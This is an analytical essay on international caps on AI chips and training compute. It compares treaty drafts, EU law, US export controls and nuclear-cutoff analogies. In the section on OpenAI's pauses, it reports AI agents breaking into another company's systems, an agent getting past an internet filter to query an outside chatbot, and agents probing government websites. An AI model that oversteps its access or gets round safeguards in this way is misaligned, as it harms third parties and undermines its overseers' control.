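Like stockpiled plutonium, some AI chips will already exist on the cutoff date. But those chips can keep training new models, much as a reactor keeps making plutonium. Exempting them is therefore closer to letting the reactors keep running than to leaving old plutonium in weapons.

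Unlike plutonium, chips lose their value quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts a chip's life cycle at only a few years.

Weights do not age. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Developers had released the weights of many of these models for anyone to download, and nobody knows how many copies exist. A copy is useless without chips to run it, but about 13 high-end chips have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights.

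Methods are partly in published papers and partly in the heads of the people who use them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A government could track that many people, but it couldn't make them forget the methods.

A training run under way occupies particular chips for weeks or months, so an inspector in the right data centre could find it. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights, so they can stop a run and resume it later, possibly somewhere else. In June 1957 American officials considered the similar case of half-finished weapons and decided that governments could complete them.

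### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research organisation Epoch AI used company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The estimate dates from 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

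Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which uses data up to the end of 2025. That implies a world total of about 20 million.

Even that figure is well out of date. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's findings, reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If growth continued at that rate, the stock would have risen from 20 million at the end of 2025 to nearly 50 million by October 2026, and about 70 percent of it would be less than a year old.

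American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Other American companies own chips too, so the national share is higher. China had about 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data but measures the chips' electricity use. If Chinese-owned chips are less efficient on average, China's share of computing power is smaller.

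Ownership is also only one way to divide chips among countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use. An American company might own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in France. A treaty that exempted each country's existing chips would have to specify which of the three countries these chips counted toward.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports a bill to make exporters verify where chips are, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China this way. If China has 11 percent of 20 million, or 2.2 million, smuggled chips could make up from under 5 percent to nearly half of its stock.

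### The draft agreement on superintelligence: chips

The texts and decisions that deal with existing AI assets differ in legal force and content. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

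| Text or decision | Status | Existing chips | Existing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence, November 2025 | Proposal | Move to monitored sites, or stay in place under monitoring | Can keep running, with limits on further training |
| Secure Chips Agreement, September 2024 | Proposal | Owners keep them | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Law | No rule | Extra time to comply, and some exemptions for older systems |
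| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Voluntary act | No rule | Can keep running |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Voluntary act | No rule | The most capable ones stop using tools |

The draft treaty covers existing chips. Under Article V, each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a site open to inspectors. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

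Scher and colleagues considered monitoring only new chips, since these will soon outnumber the old ones. They rejected the idea because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The smuggled chips, for example, amount to at most 140,000 H100-equivalents, which would be under 1 percent of the world's stock, but in a single data centre they could reach the draft's limit for a new model in about two hours.

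An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable for finding chips than Article V. The second column here assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed, using a number format that favours fast training:

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
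| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The appendix therefore allows two years for the smallest groups of chips, although Article V requires governments to register them within 120 days. The slower timetable is more realistic. Except for the very largest data centres, it would also bring each size of group under monitoring at about the time it could first complete a forbidden training run. But someone hiding chips could link several small groups, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

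Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The largest sites are harder to overlook than a few hundred chips because, like gaseous diffusion plants, they need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can detect.

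New chips would remain legal too. Article VI would have inspectors track them from the factory to a declared site, so the draft applies much the same monitoring to old and new chips. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could agree to limit annual production. A government leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger groups of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, and mention North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

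### The draft agreement on superintelligence: models, runs and methods

The draft is much more lenient towards existing models. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Models that already exceed the limit could stay in use. For example, people could keep running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, although training it took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from using weights that companies have released.

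Article II would restrict changes to old models instead. It classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and limits each run to 10²³ FLOP. For a model the size of GPT-4, that is half a percent of the original training compute. This allowance amounts to a narrow version of the right to refabricate old weapons.

A developer could try to get around the limit by training a model in many runs, each just below it. The draft doesn't cap the total compute used in successive runs on the same model. But any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse to approve the next one.

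The right to run existing models also depends on inspection. Inspectors would have to tell inference apart from training, for instance by requiring slow connections between chips. Slow connections would hinder training more because current training methods need chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Under Article VII, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check adequately. But groups of up to 16 H100s would be outside this system, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a terabyte model without inspection.

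Scher and colleagues accepted this leniency because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. They warned that a later agreement might have to control inference as well, which would be more intrusive. An old model can also improve without further training if users find better ways to prompt it, and the draft assigns a technical body to watch for such improvements.

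The draft is less clear about runs in progress. If a government discovers a run above the limits, Article IV requires it to stop the run and get the technical body's approval before resuming. But a company might have used 5 × 10²³ FLOP of a planned 9 × 10²³ when the agreement takes effect. If this counts as one new run, the company can finish it. If the half-trained model counts as one "created" before the agreement, the remaining 4 × 10²³ FLOP is post-training and is four times the limit for post-training.

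Known methods would be partly exempt. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a list kept by the technical body. Governments would ban or monitor research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips. Companies would also have to show inspectors their training code before a large run. This would reveal unpublished methods used in declared runs, but not methods that a company knew about and had not yet used.

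### Adapting old chips for inspection

An agreement can cover existing chips more easily if inspectors can monitor them without replacing them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend locating chips once, through declarations and physical inspection, and then monitoring them. They recommend tracking the chips as well as the buildings, because developers may learn to train one model across many data centres.

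They also describe a secure processor that sits beside a chip and can record the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. At first, inspectors would have to rely on cameras and regular visits. Some of this work resembles what the IAEA does at nuclear plants, but a data centre also contains customers' private data and valuable model weights.

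*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about old hardware. It describes six separate ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, and the paper warns that governments may have to replace chips whose features are not secure enough. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use, and some versions could be fitted to old chips. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three need little new technology, so governments could start with them and add devices later.

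Both papers are technical studies and contain no treaty terms. Their methods would work only if the agreement covered existing chips, since inspectors could not attach devices to chips that owners did not have to declare. Baker and colleagues also list the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not reveal hidden ones.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

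Belfield proposes controlling access to new chips. Countries that complied with international safeguards could import the most advanced ones, while other countries could not accumulate them in large numbers. Member states would first set up a registry to track each chip from the factory to its destruction, starting with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. The registry would cover both the flow of new chips and the stock, but non-members could keep the chips they already had.

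Belfield argues that this does not matter much because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company without them soon falls behind. The argument is good when export controls apply to a few countries and everyone else keeps buying new chips. It would be weaker under a worldwide cap, because if nobody could make better chips, the old ones would not fall behind. An old chip also still performs as many calculations a second as when it was new, so its age matters little to a limit expressed in FLOP.

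He acknowledges that countries outside the agreement would have more reason to smuggle chips, develop training methods that need fewer of them, or build their own factories.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but companies can train models as large as they like if they meet its requirements. Developers have to document their general-purpose models, for example, and publish a summary of the training data. The largest models also need risk assessments. Under Article 111, developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from the start.

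The European Commission recognised that some of this would be difficult for old models. In guidelines from July 2025, it told developers they did not have to retrain a model to correct past actions they could no longer undo. If information about the training data was missing or disproportionately hard to recover, they could explain the gap instead. Like the Americans who proposed the cutoff, the Commission did not make new rules depend on a complete account of the past.

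Article 111 is more lenient toward older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They are exempt indefinitely unless someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. Rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. The cutoff for the exemption, originally 2 August 2026, moves with them. Developers therefore have another 16 or 24 months to put exempt systems on the market. Stassen's postponements would have enlarged the exempt nuclear stock in the same way.

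The exemption could grow further after the cutoff as companies make more copies of exempt software. When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, it explained that once a company had lawfully put one unit of a system on the market, later units of the same design could share the exemption.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, though no law or treaty required it to, and kept running the models it had already trained. The first pause followed an incident in July, when its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, for two weeks. The pause applied to training that prepared its latest models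 for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India, and said by 25 September that it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Tool use includes browsing the web and running programs. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

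OpenAI's September decision therefore restricted the use of existing models, unlike its August pause and the draft treaty's training limits. It could do this without counting copies because it controlled the weights and the chips that ran them. Nobody could impose the same pause on a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI also kept the weights and could resume using them with tools whenever it chose.

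## Would a cap on new AI compute or training work if existing assets were exempt?

A cap that exempted existing assets would slow AI development but not stop it. If governments limited only new chips, progress would, by a rough calculation, continue at about half its present pace, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have. A limit on training runs would be stronger because it could cover both old and new chips, but it would also reduce the United States' lead more.

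### Limiting chips or limiting training

A cap on chips limits how much computing power anyone can add, while a cap on training limits how much anyone can use to make one model. Capping new chips while exempting old ones resembles banning new reactors while leaving existing ones running. A training cap is closer to the 1957 cutoff, because both restrict what machines make, regardless of when the machines were built.

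The exempt chips would still allow very large training runs. Suppose governments cap the world's chips at 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number at the end of 2025. A developer that used 1 percent of them for 100 days, at half their maximum speed, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 80 times the training compute of GPT-4. A chip cap alone would therefore give little protection to a government worried about the next few models.

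### Old chips and better methods

Suppose a country has 40 units of computing power when a chip cap begins and can never add more. If better methods triple what each unit can do with every passing year, the same chips will do the work of 120 original units after one year and 360 after two. By comparison, the better bomb design in the earlier example produced only one and a half times as many bombs from the same amount of plutonium.

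A threefold yearly gain is near the middle of the published estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that methods became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. Hardware improving at its traditional rate would have given only a 32-fold gain in that time. The researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere who made the earlier estimate in 2024 were quite uncertain, and put the time for the compute needed for a given result to halve at 5 to 14 months, a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

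| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | 40 units after one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.35 | Very small training runs | 54 | 73 |
| 1.8 | Slow end of the 2024 range | 72 | 130 |
| 3 | Round figure near the middle | 120 | 360 |
| 5.3 | Fast end of the 2024 range | 212 | about 1,120 |

The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that the gain over ten years could have been as little as 20-fold for training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from developers' switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, which nearly all leading models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

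If the benefits of new methods depend on ever larger training runs, a cap on training would also hold back some of the improvement in methods. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred million times the size of those small runs, so 1.35 is probably too low for any cap under discussion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress more directly, by finding models that match earlier ones with less compute, but it has too little data to show how far the gains depend on scale.

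A cap is also hard to set because progress is concentrated in a few changes. Methods might barely improve for several years and then improve a lot at once. A cap could also slow progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, or speed it up by giving them more reason to look for efficient methods. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years match what initially took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At that rate, a developer could legally match that model from scratch within about 18 months.

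To hold AI abilities steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. The draft treaty allows them to change the limit, but each cut would bring smaller training runs under the rule, and inspectors would have to find and watch smaller groups of chips.

### Further training and limits on research

Refabricating a bomb uses up the old one and adds no plutonium. Training an old model further differs from this because it adds new compute and the developer still has the original model.

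Governments wanted to refabricate weapons partly because weapons wear out. Models do not, but developers sometimes need to fix a dangerous flaw in a model that people are using, and a ban on all further training would prevent that. Some allowance for further training therefore makes sense, but it has to be small. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models in August 2026, which suggests that it considered further training itself risky.

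Like the limit on new models, the draft's allowance of 10²³ FLOP for each further training run would permit more as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years 10²³ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²³ FLOP at the start, which is nearly as much as the draft originally allows for a new model.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into training methods for this reason. The test halt in the 1957 package would have had a similar effect by making it harder to design weapons that made better use of the material. Strauss feared that scientists would leave the laboratories, but supporters of a research limit would see that as part of its purpose.

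The comparison is less encouraging on enforcement. A nuclear test is a large explosion, yet the governments argued for years over how to detect one. Much AI research needs only a few chips, or none. The test halt proposed in 1957 would have lasted two years at most, whereas a research limit would have to last as long as the cap. If the limit only halved the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.7, the 40 units would still do the work of 120 after two years, compared with 360 without the limit.

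### Chips that wear out

Because chips last only a few years, an exemption for particular chips would expire by itself. Suppose a fifth of the country's 40 units fail each year. After two years it has 25.6 left, but if better methods triple what each unit can do every year, those do the work of 230 original units. The failures slow the growth, but two-thirds of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel it. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.35 a year, losing about a quarter of the chips each year would be enough.

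All this assumes that owners cannot replace broken chips. If they can, the exemption becomes permanent. The exempt computing power can also grow if the rule counts chips instead of computing power, since each replacement is likely to be faster than the chip it replaces. Banning replacements would gradually shrink the exempt stock, as a ban on tritium production would have done to nuclear arsenals.

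A ban on replacing worn-out chips would gradually shut down services that people use every day. Hospitals and banks that rely on existing models would need working chips, so governments would probably allow some replacements. They could require owners to put the new chips in monitored data centres and use them only to run models. Over a few years, these inspected chips would replace the exempt ones, which could be used to train any model.

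Model weights do not need such replacement, so the exemption for an old model would last as long as anyone kept the file and had chips to run it.

### When hidden chips matter

Whether hidden chips would undermine a cap depends on the cap's type and size. If a chip cap froze China's stock at about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, another 100,000 hidden ones would add less than 5 percent. As with nuclear stocks, an error of that size matters little while both sides have large stocks.

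A low training cap is much less forgiving. The table shows how long a hidden group of chips would take to complete one run at the limit, if the chips worked at half their maximum speed:

| Training limit | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
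| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could overlook a group of 1,000 chips for a year without much harm, but with a limit of 10²⁴, even two weeks would be too long. A stricter limit keeps AI abilities lower but requires a far more complete search for chips.

Baker and colleagues describe inspection methods meant for thousands of chips running for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what training GPT-4 took. The methods therefore suit a limit around that size better than the draft treaty's limit, which is twenty times lower. Baker and colleagues also expect that people could evade the technical checks until researchers improve them substantially.

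Inspection would also get harder over time, because a hidden stock of chips that was harmless on the first day could become dangerous without growing. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a developer could get the results of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A group of 1,000 hidden chips would then need only about four months to do what had previously taken it three years.

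### Who would gain from a freeze

A cap on new AI chips today would favour the United States, as the cutoff would have in 1957. Five American companies alone hold about six and a half times as much AI computing power as China. If every country kept its existing chips and added none, that lead would last until the chips wore out.

A training cap would distribute the burden differently. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a Chinese company with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete the largest permitted training run in a little over a day. American companies could still use their extra chips to serve more customers or run more experiments, but not to train larger models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead.

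That lead is much smaller in models than in chips. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they thought the next country would have a chance to catch up within a couple of years. This is the fourth-country problem again, although the leaders in AI would give up more than the nuclear powers would have under the cutoff.

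The United States already limits China's access to AI chips without an agreement. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they were ordering few H200s and that China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

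On 16 November the Commerce Department extended these controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

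The rule covers installed chips. Data centres already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence, and any that start later with chips they already own will also need permission. Governments can therefore regulate existing chips when they want to. The rule also removed an American control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

These controls give Washington less reason to accept a joint chip cap, since it can use them to limit China's stock while its own grows. But China wants the controls relaxed, so Washington could offer that in return for a cap. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries opposed the November rule.

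In the longer run, controls may encourage China to build a chip industry that a cap would need to cover. President Donald Trump said on 20 November that if the United States refused to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If Bessent is right about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are, the American lead in chips could grow for several years without an agreement, as the lead in warheads did between 1957 and 1960.

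China has the opposite reason to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A Chinese official who believed this would object to a chip cap much as Tsarapkin objected to the cutoff in 1964.

### The talks between the United States and China

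The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level in the autumn of 2026, but they did not agree to limit chips or training. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

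Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

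The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He had earlier said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Nothing announced between September and November would have obliged either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The same seems true of the November results, unless the guardrails turn out to have substance.

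*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins." A government that believes this might accept a chip cap that kept it ahead, but would have little reason to accept a training cap that did not. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, said in the same article that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The article also dismissed three-way nuclear negotiations as unfair because China's arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and China could make the same objection to a freeze on chips.

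### Building before the date

An announced cutoff date gives everyone a reason to build as much as possible before it. The stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year even without one. If governments announced a chip cap a year in advance, a country with 40 units could expect to have about 132 by the time the cap began. Stassen postponed the nuclear cutoff by 21 months, during which the Soviet stock of uranium-235 would have roughly doubled. At the recent rate of growth, the same postponement would multiply the exempt stock of AI chips by eight.

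Chip buyers probably could not speed up production much before a cap took effect, because new factories take years to build. They could compete harder for the chips that existing factories make. Developers could respond faster with training, because those with enough chips can begin a large run within weeks. A rule that exempted older models would therefore encourage companies to start their biggest runs before it took effect, including some they had planned to start later, after more testing.

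Governments could remove most of this incentive by setting the cutoff date in the past. They might exempt only chips that owners had installed before the negotiations became public. A company would then gain no exemption for chips it bought during the talks. Few companies make advanced chips, so their sales records would help show which chips were new.

Backdating the cap would be harder for models, because governments would have to withdraw some that people were already using. Countries that were building quickly would also dislike it, because they would see the date as aimed at them.

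A government acting alone can move fast. The American chip rule took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, so companies had little time to build up stocks. Two rivals negotiating a treaty could not move that quickly. If they also waited for a complete inspection system before starting the cap, they would repeat the delay in the proposed cutoff. They could shorten that delay by starting with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find and hold most of the computing power.

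### Whether a partial cap is worth having

The best argument for exempting existing chips is that most computing power in a few years will come from chips that do not exist yet. At recent rates, the stock would grow nearly elevenfold in two years while methods improved ninefold, so the country with 40 units would be doing the work of about 3,900. With a chip cap it would be doing the work of 360, which it would otherwise have reached in a little under a year. Two years under the cap would therefore delay it by about one year.

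The size of the delay depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, progress under the cap would run at about a fifth of its previous pace. If they improve by a factor of 5.3, it would run at nearly three-fifths. These figures assume that developers keep using the same share of their chips for training and that the cap does not change how fast methods improve.

The exemption also makes the cap easier to accept, since nobody has to give up a service they already use.

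Skeptics of such a cap can argue that the danger from AI differs from the danger from nuclear arsenals. Scher and colleagues fear that a single model much smarter than humans could be catastrophic. Preventing that is more like stopping a country from getting its first bomb than like slowing the growth of an arsenal of thousands. On this view, a chip cap that leaves developers free to train a model 80 times larger than GPT-4 does not address that danger.

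A delay could still be useful to people who hold this view if researchers used the time to develop the inspection devices that Baker and colleagues say are not yet reliable, and governments used it to negotiate a training cap. But a year is not long for either task, and both governments might treat the chip cap as a reason to put off the harder agreement on training.

A training cap that covered old chips would address the fear of a single dangerous model more directly. But Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model used fewer than a given number of operations without learning whether the rule had made anyone safer. Methods might have improved enough to make a model under the limit dangerous. Governments could respond by testing models' abilities as well as counting operations, and the exchange on testing that Bessent described would help them prepare.

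Lifting a training cap could also be risky. If companies kept buying chips for other purposes, after two years they would have nearly eleven times as many, along with training methods nine times as efficient. A developer could then increase its effective training compute almost a hundredfold in one step, with no experience of the models in between. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production too, or by raising the cap gradually.

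If the main worry is the combined damage that many AI agents could do, a chip cap is worth having even if it exempts every existing chip, because, unlike a training cap, it limits how many copies can run at once. If the main worry is a single model that nobody can control, exempting existing models may be tolerable, but the training limit would have to cover existing chips from the first day.
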